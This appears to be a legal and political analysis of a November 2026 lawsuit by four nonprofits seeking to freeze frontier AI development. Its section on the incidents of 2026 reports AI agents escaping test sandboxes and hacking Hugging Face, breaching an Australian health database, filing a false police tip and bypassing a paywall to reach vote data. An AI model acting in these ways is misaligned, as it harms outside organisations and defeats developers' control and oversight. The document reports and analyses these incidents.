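# The November 2026 lawsuit to freeze frontier AI development: its political context and the public reaction

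## The lawsuit and the incidents behind it

On 12 November 2026 four American nonprofit organisations sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco Superior Court, a California state trial court. They want an injunction, a court order that would forbid all five companies from developing or deploying AI systems more capable than the ones they already have. Headline writers soon called it a "freeze". The plaintiffs rely on California's Unfair Competition Law (UCL), which lets courts forbid unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices.

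The suit concerns frontier models, which are among the most capable AI models when they are built. People first used such models mostly to answer questions and write text. By 2026 companies also ran them as AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps by themselves, for example by running software or using websites. An agent can do damage directly, and in 2026 some agents broke into other organisations' computers although nobody had told them to. The plaintiffs call such events "loss of control", a term for cases where an AI system acts against or outside its developer's instructions and the developer cannot reliably stop it.

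Nine days after midterm elections in which Democrats won control of Congress, four nonprofits asked a single state judge to stop five competing AI developers at once. Others were already trying to slow AI down, including state attorneys general, protesters and some heads of AI companies. Most of them wanted outside oversight, legislation or an agreement among developers.

### The parties

Public Citizen, a consumer-advocacy group, has the broadest remit of the four. It lobbies and litigates on issues from campaign finance to drug prices, and it called the suit a "landmark" in its announcement, *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI* (2026). Heat Initiative campaigns for children's safety online. The Alliance for Secure AI, whose legal name is Future Tech Insights Inc., works on the risks of advanced AI. Irreplaceable Education Fund, the first-named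 plaintiff, is the least known. Reuters, in a report published by Claims Journal as *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026), describes it, like the others, as concerned with holding technology companies to account.

All four plaintiffs say that advancing AI forced them to divert resources from other planned work, according to the Associated Press report that ABC News ran as *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026). The complaint includes this claim because the plaintiffs need standing, which means showing that the defendants' conduct harmed them in a way the law recognises.

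Their lead lawyer is Matthew Platkin, a former attorney general of New Jersey who now has his own firm in Newark. According to Mercer Times' *AG Platkin leads coalition urging tech firms to curb harmful AI*, while in office he led 42 attorneys general who pressed 13 technology companies over chatbots that encouraged self-harm or held sexual conversations with children. He is working with two other firms, Gerstein Harrow of Los Angeles and Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology of Washington. Platkin is not a member of the California bar, so he needs the court's permission to appear in this case.

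Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* names seven legal entities from the five company groups. Anthropic, Google and Meta each appear once. OpenAI appears twice, as OpenAI Group PBC and the OpenAI Foundation, because a nonprofit foundation controls the company that builds ChatGPT. SpaceX also appears twice, as a corporation and a limited liability company, both named SpaceX Super Intelligence ("SpaceXSI" in press reports).

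### The order the plaintiffs want

News reports differ on how much the plaintiffs want to stop. The Associated Press referred to "new AI models", while Reuters referred to further development of the most advanced models, and of products like ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. Read literally, the AP's wording would stop a company from releasing even a model that is smaller and cheaper than the one it already sells.

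The fullest account is narrower. According to EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026), the plaintiffs make two requests:

- The defendants may not develop or deploy AI systems more capable than their most capable systems as of the date of the complaint.
- The defendants may not let AI systems autonomously conduct or direct research and development aimed at more capable systems.

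In *Four nonprofits are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and SpaceX*, the blogger Hetzscholdt (2026) lists nearly the same two requests from the 63-page complaint and gives the baseline date as 12 November 2026. Both accounts paraphrase the complaint, but they agree on the substance. "More capable systems" probably describes the request more accurately than "new models".

On this reading, the companies could keep selling their existing systems and, it seems, build new models that stayed below the line. Drawing that line would be hard because a model can be better than its predecessor at programming and worse at something else, so a judge would need a test of which system counts as more capable. The line also depends on whether a company's "most capable system" is the best one it has released or the best one it has built, since developers keep some models in-house. Hetzscholdt finds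 the plaintiffs' evidence of control problems increasingly persuasive but thinks they will have a considerably harder time justifying this order.

### Five practices

To obtain an injunction under the UCL the plaintiffs have to point to business practices. They name five that they consider unlawful, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), an unsigned blog post on the complaint:

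1. recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems, with little or no human work;
2. developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the plaintiffs define as AI that meets or exceeds human intelligence in most or all cognitive domains, or superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks;
3. deploying advanced systems that pose catastrophic risks;
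4. deploying systems that hack other people's computer systems;
5. deploying systems that can escape their developers' control.

They also argue that the companies are creating a public nuisance, an unreasonable interference with the health, safety or property of a whole community.

The requested order only partly matches the list of practices. Its second request addresses the first practice, and its first request addresses the second. But the fourth and fifth practices concern things that existing agents have allegedly already done, and a freeze on more capable systems would leave those agents in use. The plaintiffs argue that the danger grows with capability, writing that today's frontier systems are "the least capable they will ever be".

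They argue, roughly, that the companies do not fully understand how their models work inside and have no reliable way to make them act as intended. They say competition pushes each company to build more capable systems anyway, so the harm will grow until somebody outside the companies stops it. Hetzscholdt objects that incomplete understanding does not imply a lack of reliable control. Nobody can predict with certainty how an aircraft or a drug will behave either, and society permits both because people can test, monitor and limit the risks. On that view, the dispute is about whether existing controls are adequate for the size of the danger, and the incidents of 2026 are the best evidence.

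Recursive self-improvement is first on the list, and by the time of the filing it was no longer a purely theoretical worry. A week earlier METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, had published "Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026" (November 2026), a study based on Anthropic's internal data. METR estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and judged that most of the speed-up likely came from AI helping with the research. Such help is a step toward AI doing research without people, though still well short of it.

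### The companies' own warnings

Much of the complaint's opening quotes the defendants' leaders. The plaintiffs' tactic is to agree with them. After describing the companies' predictions of catastrophe, the plaintiffs write that "Defendants are not wrong" and ask why anyone who believes such things should be free to continue. The quotations span twelve years, and some matter more than others.

The oldest and most colourful warnings come from Elon Musk, chief executive of SpaceX, and Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI. In October 2014, Musk compared developing AI to "summoning the demon". In April 2023, he told Fox News that AI could bring "civilization destruction". CNN noted in its headline at the time that he was investing in the technology himself.

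Altman wrote on his blog in February 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". The same year he remarked that "AI will probably most likely lead to the end of the world", but that great companies would come of it in the meantime. Scientific American's *Why I’m Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT* dates this second remark to June 2015 and says Altman was probably joking. Both statements predate OpenAI, which Altman and others founded in December 2015. The plaintiffs also quote an October 2016 *New Yorker* profile in which Altman spoke of preparing to survive a possible attack by AI. The blog post is the most useful of these to the plaintiffs because Altman wrote it himself and evidently meant it.

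Most news reports repeated an estimate by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who in September 2025 put the chance that the future of AI goes "really, really badly" at about 25 percent. The Associated Press adds that he gave a 75 percent chance that it goes well. The estimate is his rough judgement about the whole future of AI, including what other developers and governments do with it, and does not measure the danger of any Anthropic product. The plaintiffs also cite Amodei's warning about large-scale biological attacks, from press coverage of a US Senate hearing in July 2023.

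The plaintiffs cite a 145-page paper that Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, published in April 2025. The researchers wrote that AGI could plausibly arrive by 2030 and could cause severe harms, including ones that "permanently destroy humanity". They were setting out a programme of safety research to prevent such harms. The mildest statement the plaintiffs cite is from Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, who acknowledged that superhuman AI raises safety concerns and that humanity has to keep control of it.

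The newest item dates from 10 November, two days before the plaintiffs filed. That day Anthropic amended its S-1, the registration statement a US company files before it sells shares to the public. According to the plaintiffs, Anthropic told investors in it that a catastrophic AI incident could do more harm than the entire insurance industry may be able to underwrite. Companies write the risk sections of such filings broadly, because investors can sue over a danger left out. Even so, unlike a quip from 2015, the S-1 is a formal statement to a regulator about the company's present business.

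### The incidents of 2026

The complaint begins with an allegation that in July, hundreds of OpenAI's agents got out of the protected environments in which the company was running them, reached the open internet and hacked an outside platform. The plaintiffs say OpenAI did not notice until days later. The platform belonged to Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. According to Hetzscholdt, the agents gained access to Hugging Face's production systems, which run its live service, during an internal OpenAI test of the models' hacking abilities.

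This is the best documented of the incidents. OpenAI acknowledged it and Hugging Face published its own findings, according to Hetzscholdt, and researchers from METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, looked into parts of it. Hugging Face reportedly defended itself with an AI model running on its own machines. Dozens of technology companies, including SpaceX, responded by announcing a voluntary safety alliance. In *AI Cybersecurity Incidents Show Self-Regulation Can’t Work*, J.B. Branch, AI policy director at Public Citizen, which later became a plaintiff, argued that the break-in should end the illusion that voluntary initiatives can replace government action.

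The plaintiffs then list four more cases. In the most serious, an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to an Australian government healthcare database, which Australia's government has confirmed. "Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach" (Information Age, November 2026) dates the breach to June, before the Hugging Face affair, and reports that the government learned of it only in September. The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

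The support for the other three is thinner, and the plaintiffs rest each of them on a press report:

- Agents tried to hack the University of New Mexico's digital library. The plaintiffs cite a *New York Times* article of 23 September about OpenAI's models, and they allege an attempt, with no claim that it succeeded.
- An AI model submitted a false report to the Philadelphia police. The ABC News story they cite, from 12 October, attributes to officials the statement that an Anthropic model sent a false tip about an unsolved murder.
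- An agent got past a paywall to reach the state of Georgia's vote-count data. The source is a Reuters report of 25 October about Anthropic's Claude. The plaintiffs allege access to the data and do not allege that the agent changed any votes.

Beyond these cases, the plaintiffs point to reports that several developers were investigating dozens, then hundreds, then thousands of similar events. Some of these may turn out to be nothing, so the thousands are an upper bound, and nobody has counted the real incidents. The companies have disclosed far fewer, with OpenAI having published 19 cases of misbehaving agents by 16 October, according to Fortune's "OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents..." (October 2026).

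All five cases at the start of the complaint involve models from OpenAI or Anthropic, which may partly reflect how much those two companies have disclosed. Because none involves a model from Google, Meta or SpaceX, the plaintiffs' opening argument against those companies relies on what they are trying to build and what their leaders have said about it.

### From July to early December 2026

- **July:** OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face.
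- **28 July:** More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies publish "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development should that become necessary. Fortune (2026) names Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, among the signatories.
- **September:** Florida, which had sued OpenAI in June, asks a judge to bar the company from developing new models without outside oversight. OpenAI then says it has paused training of its most capable models until it has more safeguards.
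- **23 September:** The press reports the Australian and New Mexico incidents.
- **29 September:** OpenAI and Anthropic sign the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, under which developers are to have outsiders check the safety of their models. The accord sets no binding deadline and no penalty, as EconoTimes notes.
- **14 October:** The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency, sends OpenAI and Anthropic formal demands for documents on safety incidents, according to an Axios report that Bot Mutiny relays.
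- **October:** Eight states sue OpenAI, and the press reports the Philadelphia and Georgia incidents.
- **3 November:** Democrats win control of Congress.
- **5 November:** METR publishes its assessment of Anthropic.
- **10 November:** Anthropic amends its S-1. Around this time police arrest five people at a protest against the company's planned share sale, an episode that opens Tom's Guide's *A lawsuit could force OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to stop building*.
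- **12 November:** The four nonprofits file their suit.

Bot Mutiny found no ruling and no response from any defendant as of 13 November, and the circulating copy of the complaint still had no case number. Four days later, *Advocacy groups sue five AI companies* (Dino, 2026) reported no further steps in the case. No later filing or ruling appears to have been reported by early December, so no judge seems to have addressed the request for a freeze yet.

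## How the legal claim works and what lawyers say of it

To win a freeze, the four nonprofits have to show that the companies engage in a business practice that California law forbids, that they lost money or property because of it, and that the order they want is necessary to stop it. California courts accept more kinds of loss than federal courts do, which is probably one reason the nonprofits sued in San Francisco. The other two requirements are harder to meet, and how hard depends on which of the five alleged practices a judge considers.

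### How the UCL borrows other laws

The UCL "sweeps broadly", as the legal-news site JD Supra puts it. Courts read the word "unlawful" in section 17200 to cover a violation of almost any other law, civil or criminal, state or federal. Lawyers say the UCL "borrows" the other law. For example, a company that dumps waste in breach of an environmental statute has also committed unfair competition, and someone with no right to sue under the environmental statute may be able to sue under the UCL. The nonprofits therefore need some existing law that the companies break in the course of business, but it doesn't have to be a statute against dangerous AI.

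A practice can also be "unfair" without breaking another law. California's courts have not settled on one test for unfairness when the plaintiff is not a competitor. Some judges weigh the practice's harm against its usefulness, others require a conflict with a policy in a particular statute, and a third group uses a test from federal consumer law. According to Hetzscholdt, the complaint relies on both "unlawful" and "unfair".

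Under Section 17203, a court may enjoin anyone who "engages, has engaged, or proposes to engage" in unfair competition, and may make the orders necessary to prevent it. The words "proposes to engage" matter a lot in this case because much of what the nonprofits fear has not happened yet. Private plaintiffs suing under the UCL can win only an injunction and the return of money or property that a defendant took from them, not damages or penalties.

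### Staff time as lost property

Until 2004, anyone could sue under the UCL on the public's behalf without having lost anything. Some law firms used such suits to extract settlements from garages and other small businesses over trivial violations, and voters responded by passing Proposition 64. Since then, section 17204 has required a private plaintiff to have "suffered injury in fact" and "lost money or property" as a result of the unfair competition. The state attorney general and local prosecutors are exempt.

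No AI agent is reported to have taken money from the four nonprofits or broken into their computers, so they depend on a 2023 decision of the California Supreme Court, *California Medical Association v. Aetna Health of California Inc*. Justice Evans confirmed that an organisation cannot rely on its members' losses and has to show one of its own. The court held that when an organisation moves its own resources to fight a practice, that can count as such a loss.

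The medical association represents about 37,000 doctors. It objected to the health insurer Aetna's policy of disciplining doctors for referring patients outside its network. Staff spent an estimated 200 to 250 hours investigating the policy, advising members, publishing guidance and contacting regulators, according to Midpage's case summary, *Cal. Medical Assn. v. Aetna Health of Cal., Inc* (2023). The association then sued for an injunction. The Supreme Court ruled that those hours were enough for the case to continue, but did not decide whether Aetna's policy was illegal.

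At the Lectern's *Justice Evans's first opinion for the court broadens UCL standing* (2023), a post on an appellate law firm's blog, quotes the rule. It has four parts:

- The organisation has a genuine mission that predates the dispute.
- It perceives unfair competition that threatens the mission.
- It incurs costs in responding.
- Those costs are independent of the UCL lawsuit and of preparing for it.

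Mondaq's *California Supreme Court Ruling Suggests Easier Opportunities to Create Organizational Standing* calls the decision a "blueprint" for organisations that want to sue. The nonprofits seem to have followed it by claiming that their own resources were diverted. EconoTimes singles out Irreplaceable Education Fund in connection with this claim.

The allegation is probably enough to get past an early motion to dismiss, but proving it could be harder. The Alliance for Secure AI exists to work on AI risk, so the companies can argue that this spending is its normal budget and that it diverted nothing. Work on rogue agents would be a real departure for Heat Initiative, a children's safety group, but the threat to its mission is less direct. The nonprofits also have to link their hours to the conduct of five separate developers, while the medical association could trace its hours to one policy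 of one insurer. Still, the nonprofits probably need only one plaintiff with standing against each developer to keep the whole case going.

### Why federal court would be harder

A federal judge would probably be less receptive to a claim based on diverted resources. In *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024), groups of doctors who had spent time and money on studies, petitions and public education challenged the Food and Drug Administration's decisions to relax its rules on an abortion drug. The US Supreme Court held unanimously that an organisation "cannot spend its way into standing" in this way. The decision interprets Article III of the US Constitution, which limits federal courts but leaves states free to set their own rules on standing.

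A similar suit over AI has already failed for this kind of reason. Tamlyn Hunt, a lawyer in Hawaii who explained his motives in Scientific American, sued to keep OpenAI's products out of the state until the company adopted comprehensive safety measures. His five claims included public nuisance. In *Hunt v. OpenAI, Inc* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii dismissed the case for lack of standing. The judge pointed to words such as "could", "may" and "potential" in the complaint and found the harms too speculative. The judge also found that they threatened every resident of Hawaii equally and that Hunt's expertise in AI safety gave him no personal stake.

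Hunt's case also failed because an order against OpenAI would have left its rivals free to offer comparable systems in Hawaii. Hunt replied, citing a Supreme Court case on greenhouse gases, that acting against a major contributor to a problem is worthwhile even if others remain. The judge found that case different because Congress had authorised that kind of challenge. The November suit partly meets the objection about rivals by naming five developers, but an order against them would still leave others free to continue, including the Chinese companies that make the best openly downloadable models.

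The judge allowed Hunt to amend most of the complaint and remarked that OpenAI did not appear to dispute that AI carries certain risks. The Hawaii ruling also cites *Cousart v. OpenAI* (2024), in which a federal judge in the Northern District of California reminded plaintiffs worried about AI's dangers to humanity that they were in "a court of law, not a town hall meeting".

### Could the companies move the case?

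The defendants could try to move the suit to federal court, a step called removal, but they would probably struggle. A defendant can remove a case that a federal court could have heard from the start, for example because the parties are citizens of different states. Defendants sued in their home state generally cannot use that ground, and Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all have their headquarters in California.

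The other ground is that the claim depends on federal law. If the nonprofits borrow the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act for their hacking allegations, the companies can argue that the case depends on a substantial federal question. The nonprofits can weaken that argument by borrowing California statutes instead. The companies cannot normally remove a case to federal court just because they have a federal defence, such as free speech or a federal law that displaces the state claim.

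Even a successful removal to federal court might not help the companies. If a federal judge finds that the plaintiffs in a removed case lack standing under Article III, the judge must send the case back to state court rather than dismiss it, so the companies could not easily use *Hippocratic Medicine* to end the suit. As of early December, none of them appeared to have tried removal.

### Public nuisance and the lead-paint case

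Public nuisance is an old doctrine that governments have used against problems as different as blocked roads and opioids. Section 3479 of California's Civil Code defines a nuisance as, among other things, anything "injurious to health" or "an obstruction to the free use of property". Under section 3480, a nuisance is public if it affects a whole community or a considerable number of people at the same time. The nonprofits evidently have this wording in mind, since Dino reports that they accuse the companies of endangering public health and interfering with the use of property, including computer systems.

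Section 3493 is an obstacle because it lets a private person sue over a public nuisance only if the nuisance is "specially injurious" to that person. Courts generally look for harm different in kind from what everyone else suffers. Human extinction would fit that test poorly, since it would hurt the nonprofits in the same way as everyone else.

The UCL may offer a way around this. California also makes maintaining a public nuisance a crime, so the nonprofits can present the alleged nuisance as an unlawful business practice and rely on their lost staff time for standing. The Platkin LLP complaint names only the UCL in its title, which suggests this is the plan. *Stop Youth Addiction v. Lucky Stores* (1998) supports this approach. In that case, the California Supreme Court let a private plaintiff use the UCL to enforce a criminal ban on selling cigarettes to minors. A year later, in *Cel-Tech*,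 the same court held that nobody can use the UCL to bring an action that another law actually bars. The companies will probably argue that "but not otherwise" in section 3493 is such a bar. This looks like one of the most important purely legal disputes in the case, and the nonprofits could lose it without a judge hearing any evidence about AI.

If they get past it, their best precedent is *People v. ConAgra Grocery Products* (2017). Ten California cities and counties sued companies that had promoted lead paint for use inside homes decades earlier. The trial judge ordered three of the companies to pay $1.15 billion into a fund for finding and removing the paint. The appeals court upheld their liability and the use of a clean-up fund, but limited the order to houses built before 1951 because the evidence of promotion after that date was too weak. The parties settled for $305 million in 2019,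 nineteen years after the suit was first filed.

The companies in *ConAgra* were liable because they had promoted a use of lead paint that they knew was hazardous. That may be why the nonprofits open their complaint with so many warnings from AI executives, which are evidence that the companies knew of the danger. The decision also shows that a California court may impose a very large remedy when a danger is spread across millions of homes.

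But public authorities brought that case, so section 3493 was not an obstacle. The lead was already on the walls and had been poisoning children for generations. The judge ordered the companies to pay to clean up an old product and did not bar anyone from inventing a new one. California is also unusually receptive to such claims; Rhode Island's Supreme Court rejected a very similar lead-paint suit in 2008.

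Scholars disagree about whether courts should use nuisance law this broadly. Kendrick, whose *The Perils and Promise of Public Nuisance* examines the opioid cases, defends this use as a response to underperforming regulation. The nonprofits would say that AI is exactly such a case. Merrill argues in *The New Public Nuisance* that such suits conflict with the rule of law and democratic accountability, and that alliances between prosecutors and personal-injury lawyers risk runaway liability. The liability objection has little force here because the nonprofits want no damages. The accountability objection is, if anything, stronger than in the opioid cases, because none of these plaintiffs were elected.

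### The hacking claim, step by step

No California court appears to have applied these rules to an AI agent that broke into a computer by itself, so the outcome at each step can only be inferred. One alleged practice is deploying systems that hack other people's computers, with the July break-in at Hugging Face as the main example.

An obvious law to borrow is section 502 of California's Penal Code, the state's computer-crime statute, which covers people who "knowingly" access a computer and take, alter or use data without permission. If OpenAI noticed the break-in only days later, it is hard to argue that the company knowingly carried it out, and an AI agent is not a person whom a court can convict. The nonprofits have a better argument about the companies' later conduct, because by the autumn the companies knew that their agents sometimes did this and kept running them. Section 502 also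 covers anyone who knowingly provides a means of illegal access, which might describe a company in that position.

The word "deploying" raises another problem, because OpenAI could say that it had not deployed the July agents, which escaped during an internal test. The nonprofits might have a stronger case with incidents in which agents were doing ordinary work.

In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan (2026), who teaches at Yale Law School, proposes that courts deal with the missing state of mind by adding a "malfunction doctrine" to negligence law. When a model behaves in a way closely analogous to a crime or an intentional wrong, an injured person could take the case to a jury without further evidence that the developer was careless. Courts have yet to adopt the doctrine, and it would help a victim such as Hugging Face more than the nonprofits, which are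 not suing for negligence. The nonprofits could also argue that the practice is unfair or a nuisance, neither of which requires proving every element of section 502.

Hugging Face is the clearest victim, but it is not a plaintiff. The nonprofits have to point to hours their own staff spent. An official at Public Citizen wrote about the break-in well before the suit, and that kind of work might count under the *Aetna* decision. The number of hours need not be large, judging by the 200 to 250 in that case, but Public Citizen will have to show what its staff would otherwise have been doing.

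A judge could remedy this practice with a fairly ordinary order requiring the companies to isolate agents from outside networks during tests, let outsiders check the barriers, monitor what agents do and report escapes promptly. A freeze fits less well, because it would stop a company from building even a more capable model that never touches anyone else's computer. The nonprofits can answer that nobody knows how to build a reliable barrier and that more capable agents will be better at getting through one. If a judge accepts this, a limit on capability looks more sensible. The evidence would still differ between defendants, because the complaint's leading examples involve only OpenAI and Anthropic.

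### The superintelligence claim, step by step

The claim is weaker when the practice is developing superintelligence. No California statute forbids that, so the nonprofits have no equivalent of section 502 and have to rely on nuisance or on the word "unfair". Both are awkward. Section 3479 describes things that are injurious to health, and superintelligence has not injured anyone because it does not exist. A judge who weighs harm against usefulness would have to compare the probability of catastrophe with the value of new medicines and scientific discoveries, a comparison on which experts disagree enormously.

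The loss is also harder to establish. The *Aetna* rule covers a response to "perceived" unfair competition, so the nonprofits need not prove at the outset that they were right to worry. But they must still have lost money because of the practice. The companies will say that the nonprofits spent time preparing for a future technology because of their own predictions.

The superintelligence claim is stronger only at the last step, the remedy. If building ever more capable systems is itself the unlawful practice, an order against building them is a natural remedy. The nonprofits have the best evidence for the hacking claim, but that claim supports a narrow order. The superintelligence claim would support a freeze but has much less law and evidence behind it. The claim about recursive self-improvement falls in between. Companies already use AI to speed up their research, so a judge would have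 present conduct to look at, but it is hard to see which existing law that conduct breaks.

### Commentary by lawyers

Lawyers were already sceptical of this kind of case two months before the nonprofits sued. In September 2026, Law360 published an article headlined "Sue To Stop AI Armageddon? Not So Fast, Attys Say". Because it predates the nonprofits' complaint, it concerns the general idea of suing over existential risk.

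No named lawyer outside the case seems to have published a detailed analysis of the suit by early December. *Nonprofits Sue Five Frontier AI Companies to Freeze Development* (Nagle, 2026) is a short notice posted on the legal site Just Security the day after the filing. The most detailed discussion is by Hetzscholdt, whose post does not present him as a lawyer. His distinction between the evidence of risk and the argument for this particular order seems right, and it underlies the main defences the companies are likely to raise.

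### Future harm

*The AI x-risk lawsuit waiting to happen*, a post by a self-described non-lawyer, argues that US law tends to stop people from repeating what has already killed someone rather than speculate about what might. The difficulty is deciding what counts as a repetition. If a reckless car chase is illegal, a reckless van chase surely is too, but it is less clear what a rogue AI resembles. The post suggests shoddy work on a safety-critical system, such as a bridge, or keeping a dangerous pet unrestrained.

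Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* identifies a different gap. Most of the expected harm from AI lies in disasters too large for anyone to compensate afterwards, so the ordinary threat of being sued does too little to make developers careful. Weil proposes that courts make up for this by awarding punitive damages in smaller cases. An injunction addresses the gap more directly because it comes before the disaster, but for that reason a judge has to be much surer that the disaster is coming. Courts can stop a nuisance before it starts, but they generally require the harm to be highly likely.

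The nonprofits have a reasonable answer to part of this. Section 17203 covers people who propose to do something unlawful, and Claims Journal reports that the nuisance claim rests on past incidents as well as future harm. They can say that agents have already escaped and broken into computers, and that they are only asking the court to prevent something worse of the same kind. This argument works quite well for hacking but less well for extinction, where the main evidence is expert opinion, including a chief executive's rough estimate of 25 percent. A judge would want to know how he arrived at that number, even though many people would refuse to board an aircraft with a far lower chance of crashing.

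### Leaving the matter to legislators

Under a doctrine called equitable abstention, California judges may decline to hear a UCL case if it would require them to settle complex economic policy or to supervise an order that is too burdensome to enforce. A freeze could give them both reasons to abstain, because a single trial judge would be setting policy for an industry worth trillions of dollars and would then have to check, perhaps for years, what five companies were training in their data centres. In the Hawaii case, OpenAI raised a related federal defence, that AI safety is a political question. The U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii did not rule on it because Hunt had already lost on standing.

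*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) makes a more general objection to governing AI through litigation. It argues that plaintiffs tend to sue the richest defendant, who is not always the most culpable, and that a system of lawsuits would leave the industry uncertain about what it may do. The paper is about suits for damages, however. A single clear injunction would create less uncertainty but far more disruption.

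The nonprofits answer that nobody else is regulating frontier AI. They write that "no other industry is allowed to treat its own development of unsafe products" as inevitable, or to regulate itself. California precedent gives this argument some legal weight, because appeals courts have held that a judge should generally abstain only if there is another way to resolve the issue, and no California or federal agency licenses frontier models. The companies can reply that legislators have already addressed the issue by repeatedly considering AI and choosing milder rules than the nonprofits want.

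### Free speech

The companies may also argue that the First Amendment protects their models. Courts have treated computer code as speech in some circumstances, and a chatbot produces text. An order that forbids speech in advance, known as a prior restraint, is among the hardest for a court to justify. At least one defendant group is already making a First Amendment argument in another case. SpaceX's AI division is challenging a California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data, according to Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws*.

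This defence is weak against the hacking claim, because a break-in is conduct even when it is carried out with words, and the nonprofits can fairly say that conduct is what they want to stop. The defence is stronger against a freeze, since the order would also cover a model that only answers questions. The nonprofits would reply that the order limits what models are capable of, regardless of any message. Courts judge such neutral limits more leniently, but they still ask whether a limit restricts much more speech than it has to. It is also unsettled whether a chatbot's output counts as speech. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida, in a case over a teenager's death, declined to hold at that early stage that it does.

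### The breadth of the order

An injunction has to be clear enough for the people bound by it to know what they may do, and it should go no further than the violation requires. "More capable" is a vague standard for an order that a court can enforce with fines or jail. The nonprofits could fix this by proposing a measure, such as benchmarks or a limit on the computing power used in training, although either would cover some harmless models and miss some dangerous ones. They can also point out that a judge can grant less than they ask for. In *ConAgra*, for example, the appeals court cut part of the order and kept the rest.

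A smaller difficulty is that California courts are wary of applying the UCL to what happens in other states. The nonprofits have a good answer for four of the five company groups, which have their headquarters in California. SpaceX is based in Texas and would have a stronger objection, at least to an order about work done outside California.

Time may be the hardest practical problem. The companies expect to move so fast that a freeze that takes effect after a trial and appeals could come years too late. The nonprofits could ask for a preliminary injunction, which lasts until trial, but they would have to persuade the judge early on that they are likely to win. California law also requires whoever obtains a preliminary injunction to post a bond, which covers the defendants' losses if the order proves wrong. The four nonprofits could cover only a tiny fraction of what a mistaken freeze might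 cost, since Anthropic alone had revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to "Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter..." (Fortune, November 2026).

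## Other lawsuits over the pace and safety of AI

When the four nonprofits sued, OpenAI was already fighting lawsuits from nine states in nine courts. One of them, Florida, had asked a judge six weeks earlier to stop the company from building new models without outside oversight. By contrast, a group of subscribers had sued OpenAI and three of its rivals, objecting that the companies had agreed to slow down.

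These cases are a small part of the litigation over AI. OpenAI also faces dozens of private suits, and British Columbia sued it in September, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). Most of the private suits seem to concern harm ChatGPT allegedly did to particular people, and a win for the plaintiffs would not directly limit how fast anyone develops AI.

### Florida

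Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued five OpenAI entities and Sam Altman personally on 1 June 2026 in a state court in Highlands County. The main claims in the Florida Attorney General's Office's *Complaint* (2026) fall under the Florida Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act, roughly Florida's counterpart to the UCL. Uthmeier also brought claims for negligence, defective design, fraud and public nuisance.

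Florida avoids some of the nonprofits' biggest difficulties. An attorney general can enforce the trade practices act and sue over a public nuisance in the state's name, so Florida doesn't have to document lost staff time. Uthmeier also disclaimed any federal claim, which makes it harder for OpenAI to move the case to federal court. He accuses OpenAI of violating a federal law on children's online privacy, but only to show that its conduct is unfair under Florida law.

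The June complaint is about ChatGPT as a consumer product. Florida alleges that OpenAI advertised ChatGPT as safe for families even though the chatbot encouraged suicide, helped people plan shootings and made teenagers dependent on it. The state asked for damages, penalties of up to $10,000 per wilful violation, and orders barring OpenAI from misrepresenting the chatbot's risks and from collecting young children's data without their parents' consent. It did not ask for a halt to model development. The defective-design claim briefly mentions extinction, arguing that OpenAI released ChatGPT despite believing that the technology could wipe out humanity, but the state treats advice about self-harm and violence as the more immediate danger.

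On September 28, Uthmeier went much further and asked for a temporary injunction, Florida's term for a preliminary injunction. It would bar OpenAI and Altman from developing AI models without third-party guardrails and from offering ChatGPT to minors, according to Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*. Uthmeier referred to Altman's recent support for a slowdown and said that if Altman had meant it, "he can join our ask to the court".

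The new request relies heavily on the summer's incidents. *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development* (Walker and Lotz, 2026) reports that Uthmeier cited the Hugging Face break-in, the Australian health data breach and attempts to hack US government websites. He also cited an Axios report that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents. That number may be less alarming than it sounds, since most of the incidents investigated so far have caused no known real-world harm.

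Florida's request is milder than a freeze because it would let OpenAI continue under independent supervision. But it doesn't match the June complaint well. A temporary injunction normally protects the plaintiff's ability to get the relief it seeks at trial, and Florida's original claims concern OpenAI's marketing of ChatGPT and the chatbot's responses to users. OpenAI can argue that training an unreleased model doesn't deceive consumers in Florida. The state might have to amend its complaint or persuade the judge that escaping agents are part of the same nuisance.

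Florida has one practical advantage, because its court rules let a judge waive the bond when the state asks for a temporary injunction, while the nonprofits would have to post one in California. As of 13 November the judge had not decided, according to court records cited by Reuters.

OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the company wanted to work with states on policies for "the entire AI industry — not just one company". He said OpenAI had paused training of its most capable models. The day after Florida's motion, OpenAI signed the White House accord on outside safety checks. The company may tell the judge that the accord already provides the oversight Florida wants, though the accord carries no penalty.

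### What OpenAI paused

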